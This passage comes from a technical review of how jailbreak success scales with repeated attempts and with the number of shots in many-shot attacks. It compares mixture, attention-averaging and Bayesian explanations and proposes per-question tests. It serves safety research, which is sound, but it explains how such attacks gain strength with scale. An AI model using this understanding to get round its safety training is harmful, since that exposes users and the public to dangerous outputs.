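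They also describe a mechanism that could create such a minimum, using a simplified model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible replies form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the attack string shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, while a strong shift gives every request an appreciable chance of an unsafe reply. In their experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack deviated substantially from a power law, but the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed approximately straight.

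#### The hardest request in a finite set

Biroli replies that a crossover can appear without the law changing, because the hardest request in a finite test set eventually accounts for most of the remaining failures. This can explain the break at around 100 attempts on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, since his fitted distribution implies that the hardest of the 400 requests has a success rate of about 1%.

He tested this explanation by computing the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the law for the whole population until its hardest request dominated the curve, and the break came later in larger subsets. If there were a fixed minimum success rate, the break would have stayed in about the same place once the subsets were reasonably large. This is strong evidence about his data, but he did not reanalyse the data of Halder and colleagues.

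Both explanations predict the contrast between weak and strong attacks, so it can't show which is right. A strong attack raises the success rate on every request, including the hardest, so a finite set runs out of hard requests sooner. Requests are harder to break on a stronger model, so its curve stays straight for longer. The same argument applies to Llama 3 8B in the 2024 data, where attacks eventually succeeded on every request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, about 35 of the 159 requests still had no success after 10,000 attempts, so no single request could have dominated the average.

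A larger test set would distinguish between the explanations. If the tail follows a power law with an exponent of 0.4, the hardest request in a set ten times as large would typically be about 300 times harder. Under Biroli's fit for the larger Qwen model, starting from 400 requests, it would be about three times harder. If no request's success rate can fall below a true minimum, it would be barely any harder.

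Errors by the judge can also create a minimum measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, no request can have a measured success rate much below 0.001, and the measured failure rate must fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts. This may have affected Biroli's results. His main judge flagged 4.4% of the smaller Qwen model's replies as unsafe, but a human audit found that only 14% of the flagged replies were harmful. A stricter judge flagged 0.3%, and 79% of those were harmful. With the stricter judge, the expected crossover moved from about 100 attempts to about 20,000, beyond the range of the experiment.

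Biroli repeated his forecasts with the stricter judge and with labels that required both judges to agree. Across all three sets of labels, the log-normal model's errors were between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta model and 0.15 to 1.30 for a power law. The choice of judge therefore does not seem to affect the ranking of the models, although it clearly affects where the curve turns exponential.

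### Why the proof does not extend to shots

When repeated attempts are independent, an item's per-attempt success rate p determines its whole curve, and the only unknown is how p varies across items. This reasoning does not apply to shots in a shared prompt, because they are not independent.

Even with repeated attempts, the failure rate doesn't fall exponentially if the attempts share part of their input. Suppose one in ten variations of a request gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the other nine never do. The average success rate per attempt is 2%. If each of 100 attempts uses a new variation picked at random, the chance of at least one success is 87%. If all 100 use the same randomly picked variation, the chance is only 10%, because nine times out of ten that variation never works.

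Real requests behave somewhat like this. When Hughes and colleagues resampled variations that had already succeeded, they got harmful replies only about 20% of the time, though this was far above the average rate for most requests. In Biroli's model, the failure rate for a single request, averaged over variations, falls as a power law in the number of replies drawn from each variation. Averaging can therefore produce a power law within a single request as well as across requests.

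Like the variation, averaging over draws of examples in a many-shot prompt can change the shape of a question's curve. But shots differ from attempts in a more basic way, because each added example can change the probability of a harmful reply. Claude 2.0's success rates rose slowly at first and then faster, which could not happen with independent attempts.

The difference in what researchers average is less of an obstacle. The power law for shots describes the mean of the items' negative log-probabilities, whereas the one for attempts describes the negative logarithm of the mean probability. If the density of success rates is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, both quantities, computed for k attempts, fall as k^(−b) when k is large. For b = 0.3, the mean of the negative logarithms is about 3.9 times the other quantity.

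The theorem would also apply to shots if each question's curve were an exponential with its own rate, but probability theory doesn't guarantee that shape. A researcher has to measure each question's curve at many prompt lengths, with several draws of examples at each length, or derive it from a theory of how the model uses the examples.

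## Explanations that derive the shot curve from one process

Several theories derive the shot curve from a mechanism inside the model, so they predict a curve for each question as well as for the average. In one, the model averages over the examples, while in the others it treats them as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. Most do not predict a power law for a single question, and the one that does predicts an exponent that fits few of the measurements.

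### An attention head that averages the examples

Anil and colleagues support their power law with a simplified transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Early layers condense each example into its last token. An attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, then gives these last tokens equal weight and passes the average to the target question. The remaining layers produce the answer using only the question and this average. The design simplifies earlier findings that models summarise a task in a single internal vector, but those findings came from prompts of about ten shots.

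If v_i is the vector that the head takes from example i, its output after n shots is

h_n = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n) / n

As the number of shots grows, h_n approaches v, the mean over all possible examples, and the probability of a harmful answer approaches a limit. The shape of the curve depends on how quickly h_n approaches v.

Part of the gap arises because the head also attends to the marker that opens every prompt. If the marker gets c times as much attention as one example, its share of the attention is c/(n + c), which falls roughly as 1/n once n is much larger than c. This is the whole gap when the examples are identical. Varied examples add sampling error, because the mean of n random draws typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Anil and colleagues therefore gave an exponent of 1 for identical examples and 1/2 for varied ones in the April 2024 version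 of the paper.

However, the 1/√n term limits how far a single prompt is from its destination, whereas the published curves average over many prompts. If f is a smooth function of the head's output, such as the probability or the NLL of the answer, then near the limit

f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(h_n − v) + ½·f″(v)·(h_n − v)²

This derivation is for a single number, but vectors work the same way. Over random draws of examples, h_n − v averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. The last term remains because the average of (h_n − v)² is proportional to 1/n. The exponent is therefore also 1 for varied examples, and the final version of the paper gives 1 instead of 1/2.

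For example, suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer, log(p/(1 − p)), are 1 + h_n, where h_n is the mean contribution of the n examples and each contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. Between 25 and 100 shots, the typical distance of one prompt's NLL from the limit halves, from 0.054 to 0.027, while the distance of the NLL averaged over prompts falls to a quarter, from 0.0039 to 0.0010.

Sampling error cannot explain rising success rates, though. When a harmful answer is unlikely, its probability curves upwards as a function of the log-odds, so random variation between prompts raises the average probability. More shots reduce that variation, which by itself would lower average success. Any rise has to come from the declining influence of the opening marker.

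#### The predicted exponent against the measured ones

On this account, every question follows C/n + K once we average over draws of examples. Each question has an exponent of 1, so the aggregate curve does too, and the power law would describe a process that occurs in every question.

The measured exponents don't match the simplified model, which has an exponent of 1 at every model size. Fits without a floor give exponents below 0.1 for harmful answers, while a thousandfold fall in NLL on the personality tests implies an exponent of about 1.4. The measured exponents also increase with model size in the Claude 2.0 family.

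A constant floor K could in principle hide an exponent of 1, but the resulting curve, C/n + K, would bend too much. If it falls from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64, almost 90% of the fall happens by 8 shots, where the curve is at 418. A straight line between the same endpoints on logarithmic axes passes through 473 at 8 shots, and the published curves for harmful answers look close to straight.

The approximation holds only near the limit, where little of the loss above the floor remains, but on the personality tests the NLL falls by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the opening marker lowers the log-odds by 14/n. Once the NLL is small, it is roughly proportional to e^(14/n), which falls about a thousandfold between 2 and 256 shots. At 16 shots the NLL would be within a factor of 2.3 of its value at 256 shots, while a power law with the same endpoints would still be about 50 times its final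 value.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* also argues in an appendix that the simplified model must be wrong because it predicts only plain power laws, while formulas with a finite value at zero shots fit real models better. This objection is too strong, because the marker's share, c/(n + c), is finite at zero shots. It equals (1 + n/c)^(−1), which is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and n_c = c.

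The account could still hold if c varies widely between questions, because the average of c/(n + c) can then fall more slowly than 1/n. An exponent of 0.1 would require about half the questions to have c above 1,000, meaning the head gives the opening marker more than 1,000 times the attention it gives any one example. Anil and colleagues leave it to others to test whether real models work this way.

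### Bayesian updating between two behaviours

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* starts from the idea that a model has learned many tasks in training and uses the examples to infer which one it faces. In the simplest case there are two tasks, which for an attack we can call complying and refusing. Before any examples, they have prior probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. A harmful example has probability P⁺ if the task is complying and a lower probability P⁻ if it is refusing. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds in favour of complying by P⁺/P⁻:

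odds after n examples = (ρ⁺/ρ⁻) · (P⁺/P⁻)^n

The probability of another harmful answer is the average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks. This gives

p(n) = [ρ⁺·(P⁺)^(κn+1) + ρ⁻·(P⁻)^(κn+1)] / [ρ⁺·(P⁺)^(κn) + ρ⁻·(P⁻)^(κn)]

The coefficient κ allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. (The paper calls it K, but here K is the floor.)

The table shows the law for P⁺ = 0.95, P⁻ = 0.05, a 1% prior for complying and κ = 0.05.

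| Shots | Probability that the task is complying | Probability of a harmful answer | NLL above its floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.99996 | 0.95 | 0.00004 |

The first ten shots have little effect, the next few dozen change the answer, and after that the curve is flat. A question can therefore have the kind of delay seen in Claude 2.0's success rates. No mixture of exponentials can produce that kind of delay.

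Near the plateau, the remaining probability of refusing is approximately

(ρ⁻/ρ⁺) · e^(−gn), where g = κ·log(P⁺/P⁻)

The gap between the NLL and its floor is proportional to this quantity, so for a single question that follows this law, the gap falls exponentially rather than as a power law. In the table, it shrinks by a factor of about 1,500 between 50 and 100 shots, a local exponent of more than 10.

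The derivation assumes that all examples are identical. If some are more informative than others, the average over draws still falls at least exponentially, though more slowly, provided the examples are drawn independently from the complying task. The same holds with more tasks, as long as their number is finite and each gives the examples a clearly different probability.

A continuous range of tasks does change it. Suppose the model has to infer how often the assistant complies, and every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. After n examples of compliance and none of refusal, the probability that the next answer complies is (n + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession, so the NLL is close to 1/n. Bayesian updating on one question can therefore produce a power law, but its exponent is 1 again. Other smooth priors of this kind change only the height of the curve.

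#### What safety training does under this law

The two-task law offers a different explanation for the finding that safety training raises the intercept without changing the exponent. If training lowers the prior for complying, it multiplies the NLL curve's height above its floor by a constant at high shot counts. On a logarithmic vertical axis, that height shifts up without changing the shape of its curve.

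Under the two-task law, a lower prior adds a fixed number of shots to what an attack needs, whereas under a power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number needed. In the example above, cutting the prior from 1% to 0.1% adds about 16 shots, whether the attack previously needed 30 or 300.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* fitted the law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruction-tuned version had lower priors for harmful behaviour, but the behaviour returned with enough examples. The paper concludes that instruction tuning changes only the prior, not what the model knows about each task.

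The fits do not clearly support that conclusion, because other parameters changed too. On psychopathy questions, κ was 0.155 for the base model and 0.064 for the trained one. On harmful requests, P⁺ fell from 0.85 to 0.39. These parameters can partly compensate for one another, so it is hard to tell which of them training affected. In the paper's experiments on small artificial models, a form of preference training lowered the probabilities of all the tasks, including the one it was meant to favour.

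### How well the Bayesian law fits

The paper first tested the law on small models trained from scratch on artificial text. The text came from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Each prompt contained several short sequences from one of these five processes, and the researchers measured the probability that the trained model assigned to the correct last symbol of each sequence.

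They fitted four formulas to the whole curve: the Bayesian law, the plain and bounded power laws, and the log-logistic curve. The errors were almost the same, between 0.0268 and 0.0279 (root-mean-square error divided by the mean of the measured values). They then fitted only the beginning of each curve and tested how well each formula predicted the rest. The table averages the results over five models with 3 to 16 layers.

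| Share of the curve fitted | Bayesian | Power law | Log-logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law was clearly best with 5% of the points, but the plain power law was slightly better with 10%. With half the points, the difference was negligible. The Bayesian law's advantage therefore appears only when there are very few points to fit, probably between 5 and 13 per curve.

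With so few points, the number of free parameters matters a lot. For five sources, the plain power law has 15 parameters, the Bayesian law 16, and the bounded and log-logistic formulas 20 each. A less restricted version of the Bayesian law, with 31 parameters, had an error of 0.182, the worst of all. Another version with 16 parameters, which differed only in which probabilities had to be equal, had an error of 0.060, about the same as the power law's. The ranking at 5% may therefore reflect overfitting more than how the models learn.

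#### Seven real models

The researchers also fitted the formulas to seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets were two reasoning benchmarks, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts with as many shots as would fit, and discarded the last tenth of the context window because many models deteriorated there. The average errors were 0.160 for the log-logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the plain power law, and most of the differences were not significant.

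Errors differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. They ranged from below 1% to about 11% of the mean on the personality tests, but on harmful requests they ranged from 19% to more than 120%, whichever formula the researchers used. None of the formulas describes the harmful-request curves well, and those curves matter most for forecasting risk.

The personality results for the four Llama models are cleaner and count somewhat against the plain power law, which had the largest error in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The Bayesian law had the largest error in the other three. The plain power law may do worse because it has no flat section at the start.

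But these comparisons measure errors in probability, so they reveal little about how the curve approaches its plateau. A prediction of 0.999 and a true value of 0.99999 differ by only about 0.001 in probability, but by a factor of 100 in NLL. A power law and an exponential can therefore differ greatly in NLL near the plateau while barely affecting the error score. This means the fits can't confirm the exponential approach that distinguishes the Bayesian law. The paper does not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well.

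### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also describes two competing behaviours, but here the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. After N shots, the log-odds of the behaviour in the examples are

b + γ·N^(1−α)

and the probability of that behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The constant b represents the prior, γ the strength of the evidence and α the discount. With α = 0, every example adds the same amount, as in the two-task law. A positive α makes later examples count for less.

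For example, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −4 + √N. The probability is 2% with no shots, 12% after 4, 50% after 16 and 98% after 64. If safety training lowers b to −5, reaching 50% takes 25 shots instead of 16.

The paper bases the discount on earlier power-law findings rather than deriving it from Bayes' theorem. It assumes that the NLL of the nth example falls towards a floor as n^(−α), and adding up these amounts over N examples gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). Because the model assumes the power law, a good fit cannot explain where the law comes from.

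The result is also inconsistent with the assumption. Once the behaviour has become likely, the model's NLL is approximately

e^(−b) · e^(−γ·N^(1−α))

This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. In the example, the local exponent rises from 2.6 between 16 and 64 shots to 4.8 between 64 and 128. A model that assumes a power law for the NLL therefore predicts a different curve for the NLL of a single question.

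#### What the correlation of 0.98 shows

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, one each on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers tested 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 shots and combined them with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards or away from a behaviour. In the formula, steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength.

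For every combination, they drew 100 prompts, each with a random target question, and averaged the probabilities. They then fitted four parameters to 725 such averages per dataset. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers held out some steering strengths, but the fitted data included every number of shots from 0 to 128. The correlation therefore shows that the model can predict the effect of a new steering strength, but not whether a curve fitted to short prompts predicts long ones. Many of the averages also lie on a plateau near 1, where a correlation between probabilities is insensitive to the shape of the NLL curve.

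The paper reports that the model fits averages better than raw data, and compares this to the way groups of people behave more rationally on average than individuals do. The fitted curve therefore describes a population, and the discount α may come from averaging.

Suppose three questions start with log-odds of −4, and each shot adds 0.8 to the log-odds on one question, 0.2 on another and 0.05 on the third. No example is discounted. The table shows the average probability across the three questions and the log-odds of that average.

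| Shots | Average probability | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

Between 10 and 80 shots, the log-odds of the average rise by only about 0.6 to 0.8 with each doubling. Fitting these averages would make later examples appear to count for much less than earlier ones, even though all examples count equally within each question. Only fits to individual questions can show whether later examples really count for less.

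### A sigmoid law for multimodal models

A study of models that accept images as well as text uses the simplest form of this idea. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, assume that a model has a safe and a harmful mode. Each harmful example adds an average amount g to the log-odds of the harmful mode, so after k examples its probability is

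1 / (1 + e^(−(L₀ + g·k)))

where L₀ is the log-odds before any examples. This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The success rate is p_s + (p_h − p_s) times this probability, where p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and harmful modes. Like the two-task law, it approaches its plateau exponentially.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 0 to 12 examples. They fitted a sigmoid to some of their measurements and used it to predict the rest, with a mean absolute error of 3.07 percentage points of ASR and a root-mean-square error of 3.54. However, the formula had three inputs besides the number of harmful examples, such as their share of all the examples in the prompt. Because the low error reflects all four inputs together, it is weak evidence for the predicted dependence on shots.

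The success rates themselves do not fit a constant amount of evidence per example. For GPT-5.4 with image-based prompts, they were as follows.

| Examples | ASR | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| 4 | 33.6% | −0.68 |
| 8 | 44.5% | −0.22 |
| 12 | 52.2% | 0.09 |

The first four examples added 1.0 to the log-odds, the next four 0.5 and the last four 0.3. In all 21 such series the paper reports, for seven models and three kinds of prompt, the first four examples added more than either later group of four. Under the fitted formula, the three steps should be equal.

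There are at least three explanations. Later examples may really carry less evidence. The harmful mode may fail on some requests, so the success rate levels off below 100%. The theory allows for this through p_h, but the fitted formula leaves it out. Or success may rise faster with added examples on some requests than on others, as in the three-question example above. Each success rate is an average over many requests, so these data can't distinguish between the explanations.

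Zhang and colleagues do allow for redundancy elsewhere in the paper, by subtracting an amount for each pair of similar examples. This correction cannot hold for long prompts, because the number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of examples. With a constant amount per pair, the log-odds would eventually fall as harmful examples were added.

They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by clustering its internal states. Two clusters described the states better than one, three or four, according to a criterion that penalises extra clusters. This fits the theory, but the researchers collected the states under different sets of examples, so the clusters could also reflect differences between the prompts.

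### What a single question would need

Once the harmful answer to a yes/no question is likely, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is close to e^(−log-odds). The NLL therefore follows a power law in the number of examples, n, only if the log-odds grow linearly with log n. Each doubling of n must then add the same amount of evidence, so the nth example must add about 1/n as much as the first.

The next table compares this with the other two patterns. In all three, the log-odds are 0 at 16 shots and 4 at 64.

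| Log-odds grow in line with | NLL at 16 shots | NLL at 64 shots | NLL at 256 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shots (two-task law) | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.000000002 |
| Square root of shots (belief model, α = 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.000006 |
| Logarithm of shots (power law) | 0.69 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

The belief model approximates the logarithmic pattern when α is close to 1, so it can resemble a power law, but it does not explain why α should be close to 1. Laplace's rule of succession produces the logarithmic pattern because the odds of compliance after n examples are n + 1. But it fixes the exponent at 1, so it cannot account for an exponent that changes with the task or model size.

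Differences between questions could naturally fill the gap. If every question follows the two-task law with its own rate g, the late part of the average NLL is a mixture of exponentials, which can look like a power law with almost any exponent. Each question's delay would also let the ASR rise slowly at first. The two-task law with varying rates can therefore fit both the NLL curves and the ASR.

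Some evidence suggests that an example has more effect on questions closely related to it. When Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 examples from only the discrimination category and then asked it deceptive questions, the attack was ineffective. If "complying" were a single task, as in the two-task law, any harmful example should have been evidence for it. Questions within one category may differ in the same way, though probably by less, and nobody has shown that they differ enough to produce the published curves.

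The case for heterogeneity among questions is weaker for long answers, because the NLL of a long answer already combines the curves of many tokens. If each token followed the two-task law at its own rate, the theory would require tokens to differ, but questions would not have to.

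## Which tests can tell one process from an average

The power law may appear because every question follows it, or because the questions follow different curves that produce it when averaged. A test can separate these two explanations only where they predict different results, and most published results on many-shot attacks fit both.

### Results that fit both accounts

A straight line on logarithmic axes can't distinguish a single process from an average, since both can produce one. Line fitting is also a weak check on whether a power law is present. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* notes that, for frequency distributions, regression reliably confirms a true power law but seldom exposes a false one. Predicting held-out data is a harder test, but it can't separate the two explanations if the held-out data are also averages, as they were when Zhang and colleagues held out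 whole prompt configurations.

The unchanged exponent after safety training does not show that training left the learning process alone. If training halved the speed of learning on every question, each question would need twice as many shots to reach any given loss, and so would the average. On logarithmic axes, the whole curve would move to the right without changing shape. Moving a falling straight line to the right looks exactly like moving it up, so the intercept would rise and the exponent would stay the same.

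This argument works for any mix of questions, not only a gamma mixture, and for any shape of item curve. An unchanged exponent therefore suggests that training affected fast and slow questions about equally, but it doesn't show the shape of each question's curve.

The same reasoning applies to an experiment on prompt formatting, in which Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in the insult prompts, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The intercept changed substantially, but the slope hardly changed.

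A changed exponent would be ambiguous too. In a mixture of exponentials, α falls if training slows the slow questions more than the fast ones. For example, if training squared every rate, so that 0.1 became 0.01 and 0.001 became 0.000001, α would halve. If each question instead follows its own power law, the same result would mean that each question's exponent had halved.

Similar exponents across harm categories are also weak evidence of a single process. In a mixture, two categories will have similar exponents if their slow questions are spread similarly, even if one category is much harder overall. A similar spread is quite likely here, because Anil and colleagues had one model write the questions for all four categories from the same instructions, changing only the policy description and a few examples.

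### Where the predictions differ

| Test | If every question follows the power law | If averaging produces the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each question separately | Straight lines with similar exponents | Exponentials, delayed curves or sudden switches |
| Sort questions by difficulty and refit each group | Parallel straight lines | Curved lines, more so in more uniform groups |
| Remove the slowest questions | Same exponent, different intercept | A steeper curve that bends downwards |
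| Use exponentials fitted to each question at short prompts to predict the average at long ones | Predicted NLL far too low | Accurate prediction, if the questions are exponential |
| Follow the NLL after success is nearly certain | A straight line, or flattening towards a floor | A downward bend, which comes earlier in smaller sets |

#### Fitting each question

Fitting each question separately is the most direct test, and in the simplest case it needs only three prompt lengths. Suppose a question's NLL has no floor and halves between 4 and 16 shots. Under a power law, it halves again between 16 and 64, because both steps are fourfold increases. Under an exponential, it falls to a sixteenth of its 16-shot value, because the second step adds four times as many shots as the first. If the model switches suddenly, nearly all of the fall happens in one step.

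If the floor is unknown, the test needs at least one more length. Under a power law with a floor, each fourfold increase in shots produces a drop that is smaller than the last by the same factor. Under an exponential with a floor, the drops shrink much faster.

Yes/no questions suit this test best, because on long answers a researcher would have to fit the tokens separately as well.

The questions might also follow power laws with different exponents. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a useful result about such mixtures, in a study of how the effort needed to correct a model's faults grows with the model's size. The local exponent of the total drifts at a rate equal to the variance of the individual exponents, with each component weighted by its current share of the total. For falling curves the drift is downwards:

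change in local exponent per unit of ln n = −(weighted variance of the exponents)

The change in the average's local exponent puts an upper bound on how much the questions' exponents differ. If the local exponent falls by no more than 0.05 between 1 and 256 shots, the weighted standard deviation of the questions' exponents is at most about 0.1 over that range. This bound holds only if the individual questions follow power laws, so it can't replace fitting each question separately.

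#### Sorting and removing questions

Results on single questions may be too noisy to fit. Grouping questions by difficulty is a compromise that has worked in research on model size. For this reason, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted benchmark questions by difficulty and split them into equal groups. As models grew, the early trends on easy and hard questions roughly cancelled out, so average performance stagnated even though neither group had stagnated in the same way. The average then improved sharply once both groups were improving.

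For shots, the natural measure of a question's difficulty is its NLL with no examples. If every question follows the power law with the same exponent, harder groups should have higher lines with the same slope on a log-log plot. The hard group might then need twice as many shots as the easy one to reach any given NLL. Under the two-task Bayesian law, a lower prior for complying instead adds a fixed number of shots, say 20, at every NLL.

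This test can fail to detect a mixture. If a question's starting NLL is unrelated to its learning rate, every group contains the same mix of rates, and each produces the same power law as the full set. Parallel lines would then seem to support a single process even though each group is still a mixture. Grouping questions by measured learning rate avoids this problem, as long as the researcher uses one set of example draws to measure the rates and another to fit the groups.

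A more drastic version of the test removes the slowest questions. The table uses the earlier mixture, in which 70% of questions have a rate of 0.5, 18% a rate of 0.05 and 12% a rate of 0.005. For comparison, the last column assumes that all questions share an exponent of 0.5 and that the 12% removed account for a fifth of the loss.

| Shots | All questions | Mixture without the slowest 12% | Shared power law without 12% |
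|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

In the mixture, the exponent between 10 and 100 shots rises from about 0.5 to 2.0, while under the shared power law it does not change. The effect is small if the questions follow power laws whose exponents vary modestly. With a mean exponent of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, removing the 12% of questions with the lowest exponents raises the local exponent at 100 shots only from 0.45 to 0.49. A large increase would therefore be good evidence for a mixture of curves steeper than power laws.

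Schaeffer and colleagues came close to such a test when they analysed repeated attempts on Llama 3 8B, because the data had no tail of very hard requests and no power law.

#### Predicting the average from its parts

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate the average curve from the spread of item success rates, and their method can be adapted to the number of shots. A researcher could fit a curve to each question's results on prompts of up to 32 shots, extend those curves, average them and compare the result with measurements at 64 to 256 shots.

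The comparison has to use shot counts outside the fitted range, where the wrong formula fails badly. Within the range, averaging the fitted curves will reproduce the average loss for any formula that fits each question well. Suppose a question's loss follows n^(−0.5), so it halves between 8 and 32 shots. An exponential through those two points predicts a loss at 256 shots that is more than 200 times too low.

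The main difficulty is questions whose NLL falls slowly, because they determine the average at long prompts but their decline is easy to miss. A question with a decay rate of 0.005 per shot loses only 11% of its NLL between 8 and 32 shots. Assuming a distribution for these questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for items that never succeeded, makes the result depend on which distribution is chosen. A standard distribution from 0 to 1 fitted poorly because the highest success rate per attempt in most of their data was only around 0.01 or 0.1, so they had to add a parameter for the maximum.

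There is also a check that requires no assumed distribution. For a mixture of exponentials to have a constant local exponent α, the rates must satisfy

standard deviation of rates / mean rate = 1/√α

where each question counts in proportion to the loss it has left. With α = 0.5, the standard deviation has to be 1.4 times the mean, and with α = 0.08 it has to be 3.5 times the mean. If the measured rates vary less than this, the average must be getting steeper. A mixture of exponentials that produced a straight line would have to meet the condition all along it, so a researcher could check it at several prompt lengths.

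#### The end of the curve

The two accounts make different predictions once the model almost always gives the harmful answer. If every question follows a power law, the average NLL should stay on its line or flatten towards a floor. If every question follows an exponential, the average must eventually bend downwards, because a finite test set has a slowest question.

The lines for the personality tests stay roughly straight well after success is nearly certain. This is evidence against the idea that all questions follow the same exponential, but not against a mixture, because a mixture's line may not bend until after the longest prompt. In a gamma mixture with α = 1.4 and n_c = 2, which roughly matches those tests, the slowest of 2,000 questions would typically have a rate of about 0.0026. That question's exponential becomes steeper than the power law only after about 550 shots, but the experiments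 stopped at 256.

The curve for a smaller set would bend sooner, typically after about 65 shots for 100 questions from the same mixture. A researcher could split the 2,000 questions into 20 random subsets and plot each separately, as Biroli did with subsets of requests for repeated attempts. Most of the curves should bend within the range already tested, at different points, if the mixture is right, and none should bend if the questions share a power law.

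A faulty question can hide the bend. If one question in 2,000 has the wrong answer marked as harmful and keeps an NLL of 2, it adds 0.001 to the average at every prompt length. That is about as large as the whole average at the longest prompts, so the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to learning.

### Item curves in the original experiments

The experiments behind the power law already produced most of the necessary data. Saving the NLLs before the code averages them would preserve the item curves. With 400 prompts of 64 question-answer pairs, 337 questions would have complete curves and another 126 would have partial ones.

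Reshuffling the list and rerunning the code gives every question a new sequence of examples. Twenty shuffles would take 8,000 prompts and yield about half a million NLLs, because each prompt scores 64 answers at once. That takes little computation with a small open-weight model.

The success-rate data could also be used more simply, to measure how much the questions differ. The final questions are the same at every length, so each one has a record of harmful replies and refusals from 1 to 205 shots. The useful measure is the number of reversals, where a question gets a harmful reply at one length and a refusal at the next.

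For deceptive requests, the success rate was 36.7% at 64 shots and 51.2% at 128. If all the questions had the same chance of a harmful reply at each length and the replies were independent, about 46 of the 256 questions (18%) would get a harmful reply at 64 shots and a refusal at 128. If each question had a fixed threshold, above which it always got a harmful reply, no question would show this pattern. A count well below 46 would suggest that the questions differ, but it could also arise because the longer prompt contains all the examples from the shorter one.

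### Evidence below the level of the average

No published study appears to have fitted a separate curve to each question in a many-shot attack and checked whether the average of those curves matches the observed power law. The closest evidence comes from harmless tasks, and from attack experiments that recorded results for each question but reported averages.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, studied how accuracy changes as examples are added to the prompt. Earlier papers had reported that performance levels off after about four or eight examples. Schoch and Ji drew 20 examples at random, put them in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy after adding each example. They did this for five sets of examples, giving 100 sequences for each combination of model and dataset. They tested eight models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters,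 on eight datasets covering tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases.

Averaged over sequences, accuracy followed a smooth curve with a plateau. Most of the improvement came within the first eight examples, as earlier work had found. But as each individual prompt grew, accuracy kept changing erratically up to the twentieth example, with no visible plateau. Sometimes a single example made the model less accurate than none.

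This is direct evidence that averaging can create a shape in shot data, though it concerns a different average from the one in dispute. Each sequence has one order of examples, but its accuracy is averaged over a whole validation set, so the study does not show how individual questions behave. It also used at most 20 examples and did not test power laws. Its main lesson for attack research is that fitting a question's average over many draws may still miss what happens within each prompt.

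In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took each test question in a set of reasoning tasks and sorted the available examples by whether they led the model to the right answer. For most questions, most examples worked, so one random example did about as well as several. A single example known to work for the question did significantly better than the usual prompt with several examples.

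These results fit the idea that a model's answer to a question can switch as soon as the prompt contains a suitable example, and that the number of suitable examples varies by question. However, the models could already do these tasks fairly well. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but not reasoning tasks, so a single suitable example may have much less effect on a harmful request.

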